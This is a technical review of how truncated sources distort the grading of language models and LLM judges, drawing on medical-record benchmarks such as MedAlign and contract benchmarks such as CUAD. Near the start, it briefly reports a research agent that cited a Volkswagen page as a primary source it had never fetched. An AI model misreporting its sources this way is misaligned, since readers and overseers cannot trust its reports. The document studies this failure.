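Both models still overstated many claims when they had the full pages, so missing text explains only part of the problem. The exact shares are uncertain because, in a sample, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's ratings of material overstatement.

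Sometimes the source of a figure can't be traced. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report that cited a Volkswagen web page as the "primary source" for six sustainability ratings. According to the agent's log, it had never fetched that address and had tried only similar ones, which failed to load. A reader who saw the official-looking address would have no reason to suspect this.

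### When the grader's source is cut

The grader may also lack part of the document. A judge model has its own context window, and the program that prepares its input may cut the text or leave it out. The judge then can't confirm a true statement about a missing page or detect that a summary omits something important from that page.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured the extreme case, in which the judge gets no source. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked sentences from news summaries for errors. Without the article, it flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones, so having the article mainly kept it from rejecting correct sentences.

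A stronger judge did not make up for a missing source. On a separate set of claims, Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct claims accepted. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

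A judge's reliability depends on whether it has the relevant part of the source. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as with the full source. When they removed those sentences and kept the other 89%, false alarms nearly tripled. A judge that receives most of a contract may therefore be unreliable on claims about a schedule that was cut.

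An answer sheet can replace the source if a question has one right answer, as the notice question does. It works badly for summaries, because a good summary may include true facts that the reference summary leaves out. With a correct reference summary added to the article, the judge flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone.

Some interfaces reject long texts instead of cutting them, which can also distort the results. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judge models had to choose the better of two responses to inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. Two judges had windows of 32,000 tokens and rejected most of the longest items. When rejected items were counted as wrong, both scored about 46%, worse than guessing, but they scored 74% and 70% on the items they accepted. Another judge, Clef-flash, rejected 72 of 243 items but scored only 44% on the rest, so its window was not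 the main reason for its low accuracy.

### An early remedy for cut sources

Researchers knew about this problem before large language models became common judges. Earlier metrics used small models to compare a summary with its source. *LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) found that these metrics had to discard more than half of a long document on average. So a true sentence about the later pages could lower a summary's score.

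One method checks a summary one sentence at a time. For each summary sentence, it searches the whole document for the three most similar sentences and adds the sentences before and after each one to form three passages. It scores the summary sentence against each passage and keeps the highest score. The summary's score is the average of these highest scores.

They compared the metrics with expert ratings of summaries of scientific articles, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The new method scored 0.61 on both medical and physics articles. BARTScore, the same underlying metric applied to truncated articles, scored 0.39 and 0.49.

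But the experts had also seen only short passages, which Bishop and colleagues had selected by a similar search. If the search missed the relevant passage, the experts and the metric could make the same mistake. On another dataset, where the experts had considered the whole article, the new method scored 0.29 and BARTScore 0.22. It was still the best metric tested, but by a much smaller margin, and the dataset had only 40 summaries.

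*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) notes that most such metrics still assume that the source and summary fit into the model together. Current judge models can take much longer inputs, but they may not use them well. In Kumar and colleagues' test on long-document summaries, adding the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

### Four combinations of model and grader

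The meaning of a grade depends on whether the model had the evidence and whether the grader had it. The table shows the possible errors for the notice question.

| Model had Schedule 6 | Grader had Schedule 6 | Error that can result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | only ordinary mistakes by the model or the grader |
| yes | no | the grader marks "90 days" as unsupported |
| no | yes | the grader marks "the schedule is missing" as wrong, or credits a lucky "90 days" as reading |
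| no | no | the grader accepts "the agreement sets no notice period" |

If the model's input included the evidence but the grader's did not, the score is too low. This can distort comparisons between models, because a grader with a small context window penalises a model with a larger one for using the later pages.

If neither the model nor the grader had the full document, the score can be much too high. For example, the same program may prepare the text for both and give them only the first half of an annual report. A summary that covers this half well then gets full marks as a summary of the whole report, and nothing in the scores would reveal the problem.

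A human grader often has the complete file when the model does not. This affects how to interpret the clinicians' grades in MedAlign, a benchmark of patient records. Suppose a doctor gives a summary a low grade because it omits a drug allergy recorded ten years ago, but the model received only the last three years of the record. The doctor is right that the summary is unsafe to use, but the grade doesn't show that the model overlooked the allergy, and a model that reads more carefully would not have done better.

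### Better grading and what it costs

One solution is to split the answer into separate claims and check each against passages located in the full document. This can be fast. Bishop and colleagues' method took 8 seconds for 15 summaries, compared with 134 seconds when it scored every sentence of the source and 1 second for the metric that truncated the source. Kumar and colleagues reduced false alarms by a further 14% by numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each error it reported, and the judge still detected almost as many errors.

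However, the search can miss the relevant passage, and some claims need several passages to support them. Bishop and colleagues' method scores each passage separately, so it would not score either clause 14 or Schedule 6 as fully supporting the notice period. A judge should receive both together, as in ALCE.

A grader that only checks claims also can't find what an answer leaves out. To do that, it needs a list of facts the answer should contain. *Gavel* (2026) uses such checklists for summaries of civil rights lawsuits. An agent searches the case documents for the items on the list, using 36–54% fewer tokens than methods that read everything. Searching this way was still less accurate than extracting the items from summaries written by experts, which are expensive to produce.

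A second solution is to give the judge both the text the model received and the full document, and ask for two grades. If the model received only the first 200 pages of the supply agreement, its possible answers would get these grades.

| Answer | Against the shown text | Against the full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Schedule 6 is missing" | correct | does not answer the question |
| "90 days" | unsupported | correct |
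| "30 days" | wrong | wrong |

The grade against the text the model was shown is the better measure of reading, and the other grade shows whether the answer is useful. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) applies the same principle to research agents by having human annotators compare each sentence of a report with the plan, notes and list of sources that the writing agent received.

Grading each answer against both the text the model received and the full document requires more input. If the model received 180,000 tokens of a 300,000-token annual report, the judge has to read 480,000 tokens per answer. At Claude Opus 5.5's price, that costs $1.92, or $1,920 for a thousand answers. Using a separate call for each grade costs about the same as using one call for both, and it keeps the judge from confusing the texts. The full document may still be too long for the judge to use well, so the evaluator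 should test the judge on statements whose evidence is in different parts of it.

Finally, experts can check a sample of the judge's decisions. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled all 492 sentences of 100 summaries without seeing the judges' decisions. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the least accurate on up to 29%. Experts are expensive and don't always agree with each other. They also need access to the full document, or they may miss the same things the judge does.

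An evaluator can use such a sample to correct the judge's overall result. If the sample shows what share of wrong statements the judge flags (the detection rate) and what share of correct ones it flags (the false alarm rate), then

true share of errors = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose 10% of the sentences in a set of summaries are wrong. At the rates Kumar and colleagues measured, the judge would flag 36% of all sentences if it had the article and 81% if it did not. The formula recovers the true 10% in both cases, but only if the rates are exact. If the expert sample underestimated the false alarm rate by two points, the corrected figure would be 13% with the article and 22% without it. Expert checks can therefore correct the results of a reasonably good judge, but they help much less if the judge never had the source.

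## Long patient records in medicine

A patient's record grows with every visit, and later entries often replace earlier ones. Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents*, give the example of an insulin dose that a doctor has increased. Both doses are in the record, but only the newer one answers a question about current treatment. If a program cuts off the newest entries, a model can quote the old dose correctly from its input and still be wrong about the patient.

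### MedAlign

*MEDALIGN* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023) collected 983 instructions that 15 clinicians would have liked to give an AI assistant, such as summarising a patient's asthma care plan. To protect privacy, the clinicians wrote them without looking at any records. A keyword search then matched instructions with real patients, and clinicians wrote reference answers to 303 of the instructions. Nine clinicians graded and ranked six systems' answers to these instructions without knowing which system wrote which answer.

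None of the records fit into a 2,048-token window, and only 19.6% fit into the 32,768 tokens that GPT-4 could read at the time. Fleming and colleagues set aside space for the instructions and a 256-token answer, then filled the rest of the window with the newest part of the record. They also had GPT-4 read the whole record from oldest to newest in 30,000-token pieces and let it revise its answer after each piece.

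| System | Window in tokens | Part of the record received | Correct | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reading in steps | 32,768 | all | 65.0% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4 | 32,768 | newest | 60.1% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4, restricted | 2,048 | newest | 51.8% | 59.8% |
| Vicuña-13B | 2,048 | newest | 35.0% | 40.1% |
| Vicuña-7B | 2,048 | newest | 33.3% | 39.8% |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | 2,048 | newest | 31.7% | 26.9% |

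GPT-4 with its normal context window beat Vicuña-13B, a small open model, by 25.1 points. When Fleming and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same limit as Vicuña, counted in Vicuña's tokens, the lead shrank to 16.8 points. About a third of the original gap therefore came from GPT-4's larger window. Few later papers on patient records include such a restricted run, although it needs only one extra setting.

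The benefit of reading the whole record is less certain. Reading in steps produced 15 more correct answers than the single call, but the clinicians who compared the systems' answers slightly preferred those from the single call.

### What 51.8% implies

In the restricted run, GPT-4 received fewer than 1,800 tokens of each record. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) reports that the records average about 78,000 tokens per patient, so GPT-4 saw about 2% of a typical one. It still answered 157 of the 303 instructions correctly. With up to 18 times as much text, it answered only 25 more correctly.

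The 51.8% is therefore a poor measure of how well GPT-4 reads long records. The score is probably high partly because the newest text contains a disproportionate share of the evidence. The clinicians wrote the reference answers as if someone had asked the question on the date of the last entry, and some instructions concern recent events, such as the latest annual check-up. GPT-4 may also have relied on general medical knowledge, although 223 of the 303 instructions require finding or summarising something in the record. If the record doesn't contain the answer, "not recorded" is the right reply whether the model is given 2% of the text or all of it.

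Fleming and colleagues did not test GPT-4 without any record, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed. Suppose GPT-4 was right 80% of the time when it had the evidence. The formula for coverage and accuracy then gives the restricted run a coverage of 53% if GPT-4 was right 20% of the time without the evidence, but only 30% if it was right 40% of the time. A later system that scores 55% on MedAlign may have used almost none of the record.

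The clinicians graded with the complete record, so some of the answers they marked wrong are probably accurate descriptions of the text the model received.

The automatic metrics COMET and UniEval compare an answer with its source as well as with the reference answer. Their input limits are small, so Fleming and colleagues gave them snippets of the record retrieved by BM25. COMET's rankings agreed with the clinicians' almost as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other (a Kendall's tau of 0.37, compared with 0.44). But BERTScore, which does not use the record, reached 0.34, and UniEval's score for factual consistency with the source reached only 0.09, so the snippets seem to have added little. COMET also did not reliably reproduce the clinicians' order of the three GPT-4 versions, which differ mainly in how much of the record they received. Using it to measure the effect of a longer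 context window could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Accuracy and the number of reasoning steps

An average MedAlign record would now fit easily into a leading model's context window, but researchers may still shorten it. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (June 2026), Basu sorted 301 MedAlign questions by the number of reasoning steps they require. Finding the current allergy list takes one step, deciding whether a patient qualifies for extra breast cancer screening takes three, and summarising all specialist consultations takes at least four. Three doctors also sorted a sample of 50 questions, and their majority agreed with the paper's labels on 47.

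Basu limited each record to 8,000 characters, or about 1,600 to 2,000 tokens, although he gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's context window as 200,000 tokens. About 95% of the records lost text. The first three rows of the table show the models' accuracy, and the fourth shows a second run of Claude with the limit raised to 32,000 characters. The last two rows come from his check of whether the shortened records still contained the answers. All figures are percentages.

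| | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 26.1 | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6 | 28.3 | 21.4 | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, four times the text | 30.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| At least one word of the reference answer present | 79.3 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 93.1 |
| At least 30% of its words present | 44.1 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 39.2 |

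Basu concludes that the models fail because the questions require more reasoning, and that his audit rules out the cuts to the records as the cause. The audit took the words of four or more letters from each reference answer, left out very common ones, and looked for the rest in the shortened record. Under the looser criterion, one matching word counts as support, so longer answers are more likely to count as supported. If each word had a 30% chance of being in the shortened record, an answer with four such words would count as supported 76% of the time and one with eight words 94% of the time. The figures for complex questions may therefore be higher only because their reference answers are longer.

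The 30% criterion is stricter but still weak. If the reference answer is "The patient takes lisinopril daily", a shortened record that contains "patient" and "daily" has half of the counted words, so it meets the criterion without naming the drug. Even by this standard, half or more of the questions lacked support at three of the four levels. Basu also looked for sentences with a similar meaning and found at least one for 74 to 87% of the questions. But a sentence about a blood test from 2015 has much the same meaning as a sentence about one from 2019, and only one of them may contain the answer.

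Basu gives two replies to the objection that cutting the records caused the errors. First, he says he cut records about equally often at every level, so the cuts could not have produced the differences between levels. But equally frequent cuts still lower coverage more for questions that need more passages, so accuracy could fall from level to level even if the model reasoned perfectly.

The second reply is the rerun with four times the text. Basu argues that if missing text had caused the decline, more text should have made it less steep, but it became steeper. However, 32,000 characters is only about a tenth of an average record. If the evidence were placed at random, going from 2% to 10% of the record would raise the chance that the text includes all the evidence by eight points for questions that need one passage and by about one point for those that need two. Missing text could therefore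 also explain a steeper decline, but accuracy on the one-step questions should then have risen, and it stayed at 30.6%. Overall, Claude answered 64 questions correctly with the longer text and 74 with the shorter one. This extra text did not help Claude, which supports Basu's argument, but we can't infer from the rerun what Claude would do with the whole record.

The types of error suggest that Claude lacked evidence. The judge model classified 59% of Claude's responses as omissions, meaning that Claude did not answer, refused, or gave an irrelevant response. The share rose from 52% for one-step questions to 73% for those with four or more steps. When Basu told Claude to quote the relevant entries before answering, omissions rose to 76% and invented facts fell from 9.6% to 0.3%. He attributes this to the model recognising that the evidence was insufficient. If he is right, many of these omissions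 were the best responses Claude could have given with the text it received.

Adding a few passages also helped in one case. Basu used semantic search to pick five 200-character snippets from the record and placed them before the shortened text. Claude then answered 40.5% of the 111 one-step questions correctly, up from 30.6%, a gain of 11 questions. The difference could partly be chance, but it suggests that some of the facts were in the part he had cut.

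Under these conditions, the evidence reasonably supports the claim that accuracy falls as questions require more steps. All three models received the same text and showed the decline, and so did two models trained for reasoning. The decline also appeared among comparison questions alone, where Claude's accuracy was 50.0% at two steps, 26.7% at three and 20.0% at four or more, though these groups contain only 16 to 30 questions. It is still unclear whether harder reasoning or missing evidence caused the decline.

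A hospital can't use the absolute figures to estimate how often Claude would answer correctly from a patient's record. Claude scored 24.6% overall and GPT-5.4 scored 30.2%, while the much older GPT-4 scored 51.8% on a very similar set of questions with about the same amount of text. Stricter grading explains part of this gap. In a sample of 100 answers, the judge model accepted 14, a strict doctor 13 and a lenient doctor 26. The choice of text may explain more. Basu put the entries in date order but doesn't state whether he kept the oldest or the newest. If he kept the oldest, his models weren't given the newest entries, as GPT-4 was, and often couldn't have answered even a one-step question about current allergies.

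The simplest way to settle this would be to run the same questions on uncut records, since an average record takes up less than half of the context window that Basu gives for Claude. Basu could also label each shortened record as sufficient or insufficient, then compare accuracy across the four levels using only questions that the models had enough text to answer.

### Position in the record and position in the input

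In his other paper, from August 2026, Basu reports a lost-in-the-middle effect in patient records. He located the reference answers to 270 MedAlign questions in the records, divided the records into tenths from oldest to newest, and compared the accuracy of six systems. Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, when the answer was 20–30% of the way through the record and lowest, at 37.6%, when it was 70–80% through. The abstract leads with this gap of 21.9 points.

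The gap between the middle and the edges is much smaller. Basu defines the middle as the part from 30% to 70%, where accuracy averaged 43.2%, compared with 45.2% elsewhere. He reports both gaps and argues that the larger one, 21.9 points between the best and worst tenths, is the worst-case risk for a patient. But both of those tenths lie outside the middle, so that gap is between two parts of the edges.

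Chance alone could produce a gap this large between the best and worst tenths. The 95% confidence interval runs from 46.3% to 71.0% for the best tenth and from 23.2% to 52.5% for the worst. If every tenth had the same true accuracy and each measurement were about as uncertain as these two, the highest and lowest results would still differ by about 21 points on average.

A more basic problem is that some of the six systems have small context windows. According to the paper's Appendix C, the six are those in MedAlign's clinician-reviewed release, including the GPT-4 run restricted to Vicuña's window. Basu apparently scored the answers that Fleming and colleagues had published in 2023. The appendix doesn't state this outright, and it mentions running the open models locally, but their windows are the same size either way.

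Four of the six systems therefore received only the last 2,048 tokens or fewer, about the newest 2% of an average record. An answer 25% or 75% of the way through the record was almost always outside their input. GPT-4 with the larger window received roughly the newest two-fifths of an average record. The position with the highest accuracy was thus usually in text that only one of the six systems, GPT-4 reading in steps, had received.

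Basu reports that all six systems show the same U-shaped curve, which he takes as a sign that the effect is general. The shared curve is better evidence against a position bias, because systems that never received most of the record can't have overlooked its middle. Questions about some parts of the record may be easier, or their answers may appear again in recent notes. The original U-shaped curve came from moving the same passage within the input, which avoids these problems.

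In another experiment, Basu put 83 of the questions to Qwen2.5-7B, using different methods to select the text it received. His own method scored 25.3%, compared with 2.4% for BM25 and 3.6% for what he calls "full context". He had cut the full context to 16,384 tokens, which removed the newest entries from long records, while the selection methods could search the whole record. He acknowledges in an appendix that this accounts for part of his method's advantage.

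It is also unclear whether the answers depended on the evidence. With Basu's method, Qwen answered 22.2% of questions correctly when the selected text included a sentence he had marked as evidence and 25.0% when it did not. When Qwen received only the marked sentence and the five latest entries, it scored 10.8%. Basu thinks that many questions require several entries and that his method supplies better context for them. Poorly marked evidence could also explain these results, since a sentence counted as evidence if it shared one word with the reference answer.

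The paper includes a check of this one-word criterion, under which BM25 found the evidence for 98.8% of the questions. When Basu instead used a small model to judge whether one text followed from the other, the figure was 45.8%. Basu also counted one shared word as support in his June audit, so its figures of 79 to 95% may be inflated in the same way.

### Adding and removing whole notes

*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether answers depend on the record. It uses four sets of questions based on MIMIC, a collection of anonymised records from an American hospital. Each question comes with one or more notes known to contain the answer. Models were asked every question with no notes, with only the patient's other notes, with all notes, and with only the relevant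 notes. These settings match four of the five conditions described earlier for testing dependence, leaving out only altered evidence.

The table shows results for EHRNoteQA, a set of 962 questions that often require combining information from several hospital discharge summaries. A judge model scored answers to the open questions out of 100, and the multiple-choice columns show percent accuracy.

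| Notes in the input | Open, Qwen2.5-7B | Open, Qwen2.5-32B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| Other notes only | 25.2 | 25.6 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| All notes | 70.5 | 67.9 | 78.8 | 91.0 |
| Relevant notes only | 74.4 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 90.3 |

Without any notes, the larger model answered 58% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so its 91% score with all notes includes many questions for which it didn't need the record. AlMannaa and colleagues see the 58% score as strong evidence that the model had memorised the records, but it scored 0.7 on the open questions without notes, which is hard to explain if it remembered the patients. It more likely chose the most medically plausible option, or found hints in the wording of questions that GPT-4 had helped to write.

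They also conclude that smaller models memorise more, because these often scored higher than larger models when neither had the relevant notes. On questions about radiology reports, for example, the 7B model scored 39.1 without notes and the 32B model scored 3.9. A measure of similarity to the reference answers gave the smaller model 71 out of 100 and the larger model almost nothing. The larger model probably declined to answer, while the smaller one guessed. The judge's rubric penalises contradictions but allows additional information, so a vague guess could earn points.

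On the open questions in the table, the full set of notes raised Qwen2.5-32B's score by 67 points. Removing the relevant notes eliminated 42 of those points, or 63%. The patient's other notes supplied the remaining 25, perhaps because hospital notes repeat the same diagnoses and treatments. In the multiple-choice version, removing the relevant notes eliminated 99% of the benefit, so the form of the question can affect how replaceable the same notes appear.

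The model scored 8 points higher on the open questions when given only the relevant notes than when given all of them. It had the evidence both times, so the other notes must have made the task harder. Retrieval might bring the same benefit without anyone marking the relevant notes in advance. To test this, AlMannaa and colleagues combined keyword search with an embedding model, reranked the results, and passed them to the model in date order, either as 512-token chunks or as the whole notes those chunks came from. These are Qwen2.5-32B's scores for patients with more than 8,000 tokens of notes. The last column is for EHR-DS-QA, whose questions each concern a single note.

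| Input | EHRNoteQA, open | EHRNoteQA, multiple choice | EHR-DS-QA, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 62.5 | 89.8 | 50.3 |
| Relevant notes only | 74.2 | 88.8 | 51.9 |
| 5 chunks | 60.4 | 80.5 | 58.0 |
| 15 chunks | 73.5 | 81.0 | 55.7 |
| Whole notes for 7 chunks | 72.0 | 91.7 | 52.8 |

AlMannaa and colleagues conclude that retrieval outperforms giving the model all the notes. Their results support this for open questions when the search returns enough text. But with 5 chunks the model did slightly worse on the open EHRNoteQA questions than with all the notes, and on the multiple-choice version it scored about 9 points lower with chunks. They also tried six retrieval settings for each model, so the best of the six will look good partly by luck.

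Their comparison by type of question may be more useful to a hospital. It covers 185 EHRNoteQA questions and combines three measures of quality. Of the 41 questions about changes over time, the answer based on all the notes was better for 53.7% and the answer based on retrieval for 36.6%. Of the 47 questions about topics such as discharge instructions or a patient's mental state, the retrieval answer was better for 61.7% and the all-notes answer for 27.7%. The two tied on questions about specific facts such as drugs and laboratory values. Retrieval can find the entry that records a higher insulin dose but may miss the entries that show when and why the dose changed.

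### Two studies that report their cuts

Haghifam and colleagues built a memory system that reads a patient's record entry by entry and separates facts that still apply from those that newer entries have replaced. They compared it with a baseline called "Full Context", which gives the model the raw record. They warn that this baseline doesn't always include the full record, because the program drops the oldest entries first when a record is too long. With GPT-5, this happened to 329 of the 496 inputs from MedMemoryBench, a set of invented patients whose complete records average 719,000 tokens. It also happened to some of the questions in MIMIC-QA, a benchmark they created, but to none in the other two benchmarks. The main text therefore states which end of the record is cut and, for the worst-affected benchmark, the share of inputs cut. An appendix gives the remaining statistics.

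On MedMemoryBench, GPT-5 scored 63.2 with the raw record and 63.8 with everything in the memory system. Two-thirds of the raw inputs had been truncated and had lost their oldest entries, so the memory system may have matched only a shortened record. The similar scores therefore don't show that it preserved all the useful information in the full record. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the raw-record baseline scored 30.5, but each model had its own input limit, so part of the gap between the models may come from differences in the text they received.

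Using the raw record often gave better results than using the memory system in its normal configuration, which passes on only selected memories. Truncation does not explain this, because GPT-5 also scored higher with the raw record on the two benchmarks where nothing was cut (42.5 to 36.9 and 51.8 to 49.0).

In another experiment, Haghifam and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the facts that the memory system classified as current, and its score on MIMIC-QA fell from 85.3 to 53.5. On the two benchmarks without truncation, leaving out the history made little difference. Dropping the oldest entries may therefore greatly lower scores on one set of questions about hospital patients while barely affecting scores on another.

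Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, used patient records short enough for most of the models they tested to read in full. They asked 1,664 questions about 183 patients screened or treated for breast cancer, whose records ran from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. They ran all 16 models on local hardware with 160 GB of memory, which was too little for two of them. Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for a simple search for fixed strings of text. A clinical review found significant errors in 2.9% of the Llama model's answers.

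Length made little difference to the best models. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was 96.4% on the shortest quarter of the records and 93.8% on the longest. Saukkoriipi and colleagues point out that the quarters also differ in patients and questions, so length may not have caused even this small decline. The scores are far higher than those on MedAlign, but the records were shorter, the questions were narrower, and the models received all of the text.

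Two models adapted to Finnish, Poro 2 8B and 70B, had context windows too small for many of the records. The results table marks their scores as covering only 955 of the 1,664 questions. The larger Poro model scored 90.6% on these, which is not directly comparable to Llama's 95.3% because Llama's score includes the long records. In a separate analysis by record length, the larger Poro model's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the shortest quarter of the records to 6.2% on the longest, and the smaller model's fell from 74.5% to 0.9%.

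If the 709 excluded questions counted as wrong, the larger model's score would fall from 90.6% to 52%. A hospital with records of this length should expect a score closer to 52%. The 90.6% figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know how well the model reads Finnish records that fit in its window.

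## Contracts and court opinions in law

A contract amendment can replace a clause the parties signed years earlier, and a court can overrule its own decisions. A clause may also depend on a definition 20 pages earlier, a schedule at the end, or an exception under another heading. Lawyers often ask whether a contract contains a certain kind of clause at all, and answering "no" correctly requires checking the whole text.

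### A clause without its exception

Suppose a 60-page service contract contains these provisions:

- Clause 1 defines "Confidential Information" and includes customer lists in it.
- Clause 8 limits the supplier's liability to $500,000.
- Clause 21 removes that limit for leaks of Confidential Information.

Two years later, the parties sign an amendment that deletes clause 21 and raises the limit in clause 8 to $2 million. The buyer's lawyer asks what limit applies if the supplier now leaks the buyer's customer list. The model's answer depends on how much of the contract and amendment it receives.

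| Shown text | Answer it supports |
|---|---|
| Clause 8 | $500,000 |
| Clauses 8 and 21 | no limit, if a customer list is Confidential Information |
| Clauses 1, 8 and 21 | no limit |
| Clauses 1, 8 and 21, and the amendment | $2 million |

Even before the amendment, the model would have answered wrongly if the search had returned only clause 8. This error is harder to detect than the missing Schedule 6 in the supply agreement. Clause 14 mentioned that schedule, but nothing in clause 8 suggests an exception. A citation to clause 8 would pass the usual checks, because the clause exists and supports "$500,000". A judge model that saw only clause 8 would probably call the text sufficient.

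Following cross-references from clause 8 would not help either, because clause 21 refers to clause 8 and not the other way round. After finding clause 8, the system would have to look up which clauses refer to it.

### CUAD and reading in windows

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used test of contract review. Law students marked 13,101 clauses of 41 types in 510 contracts from American public filings, and experienced lawyers checked their work. The contracts run from a few pages to more than a hundred, and on average only 0.25% of a contract is relevant to any one type of clause.

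The early language models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested could take only about 512 tokens, less than a page of a contract, so the researchers moved a sliding window over each contract and had the model mark the relevant words in each window. More than 99% of the training examples contained no relevant words, so models trained in the ordinary way learned to mark nothing. The researchers rebalanced the examples to prevent this.

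The best model tested, DeBERTa-xlarge, could find 80% of the relevant clauses, but only 44% of the passages it marked in doing so were relevant. For BERT-base, an older model, the figure was 8.2%. A lawyer could save time with such a tool but could not rely on it to show that a clause is absent. Suppose half of all contracts contain one non-compete clause each, and the tool misses 20% of those clauses. Even with no false alarms, one in six of the contracts it reported as having no such clause would contain one.

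Splitting contracts into windows does little harm on CUAD because the task is to find clauses of a given type, and most can be recognised on their own. A model could mark clauses 8 and 21 in separate windows without working out that one overrides the other. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can find such clauses, but not that it can tell what the contract as a whole provides.

Other early researchers avoided long contracts or shortened them. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal tests, left CUAD out, partly because all models scored so low on it. *LLMs for LLMs* (Klem and Al, 2025) describes a study that cut Swiss and European legal documents to 2,048 tokens each.

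Klem and Al instead split the CUAD contracts into chunks of equal size. For each pair of neighbouring chunks, they added a third made of the second half of the first and the first half of the second. They asked Qwen2-7B, a small open model, about every chunk and used two rules to choose among its answers. One rule favoured answers from the part of a contract where answers to that question usually appear. The other favoured unusual answers, since most chunks produce similar wrong ones. The table shows the share of about 20,900 answers that an automatic measure accepted.

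| | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chunks | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| With overlapping chunks added | 26.8% | 51.9% |

The overlap helped only with the detailed prompt, which told the model to quote the contract word for word or reply "Does not exist". The overlaps nearly double the number of chunks, and Klem and Al suspect the simple prompt produced too many false answers for their rules to sort out. They also warn that automatic measures are too coarse for short legal answers.

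They therefore used human graders to compare Qwen2 with DeBERTa on 102 contracts. Qwen2 gave 250 more correct answers, but only 34 more when they left out correct replies that a clause did not exist. Most of the improvement thus came from recognising that a clause was missing. This is useful to a lawyer, but a model that overlooks many clauses also gets these questions right. *ContractEval* (2025) has since used CUAD to test newer models, again including questions with no relevant clause.

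### Whether the search returned the right passage

In a retrieval system, an evaluator can check the search before the model answers. Pipitone and Alami (2024), in *LegalBench-RAG*, do this by recording the exact position of each answer. Their benchmark has almost 6,900 questions on 714 contracts, merger agreements and privacy policies. One question asks whether the licences in a software contract are non-transferable, and its label is the range from character 44,579 to character 45,211. They then calculate:

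span recall = marked characters retrieved / all marked characters

span precision = marked characters retrieved / all characters retrieved

The marked passage is 632 characters long, so a single 500-character chunk can recall at most 79% of it. A chunk from the wrong page scores zero, even if it comes from the right contract.

Pipitone and Alami's tables show better results for plain 500-character chunks than for a splitter that tries to keep paragraphs and sentences whole, although they conclude that the latter worked best. Averaged over the benchmark's four collections, the top eight chunks contained 31.9% of the marked text with plain chunks and 26.3% with the other splitter. (The table lists an overall figure of 34.5% for plain chunks, which does not match the average of its four results.) Merger agreements were by far the hardest, with even 64 chunks containing less than 30% of the marked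 text.

Every question in the benchmark names a contract and has its answer in that contract. Good span recall therefore shows that a search can find a passage known to exist, but not whether the system would detect that a clause is missing or that an amendment in another file has changed one.

*StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) tries to keep legal provisions together. It makes each section a chunk where possible, puts the chapter and section number at the top, and adds 200-character summaries of up to three provisions that the section refers to. The number matters because an ordinary splitter can produce a chunk that starts "(a) where he is accused" with no sign of which section it belongs to.

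On a smaller version of LegalBench-RAG with 776 questions, the top eight chunks reached a span recall of 48.2% with StrucChunk and 23.6% with an ordinary splitter. But StrucChunk's chunks are longer, so eight of them contain more text. Dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of how much text each search returned relative to the marked passage. By this estimate, StrucChunk returned only 4–8% more text than the ordinary splitter in each row below.

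| StrucChunk | Span recall | Ordinary splitter | Span recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 chunks | 24.9% | 8 chunks | 23.6% |
| 4 chunks | 36.6% | 16 chunks | 33.9% |
| 8 chunks | 48.2% | 32 chunks | 43.6% |
| 16 chunks | 57.0% | 64 chunks | 51.3% |

For about the same amount of text, the advantage is 1 to 6 points, not 25. Singh and colleagues also claim an 83% improvement over the best published result, but they compare their score with the 26.3%, not the higher figure for plain chunks in their own table.

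The gains on statutes look larger. On India's code of criminal procedure, the right section was among the top five chunks for 80.4% of questions, up from 55.7%. But the authors wrote these questions with AI help, and their paper still has the placeholder "X/100" where it should report how often a second annotator agreed.

On 3,730 questions about Thai financial law, StrucChunk found the right section 85.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for fixed-size chunks. Making each section a chunk, without the headings and summaries that StrucChunk adds, reached 86.1%. The summaries helped slightly with sections that refer to other provisions (83.2% with them, 81.3% without) and hurt slightly with the rest.

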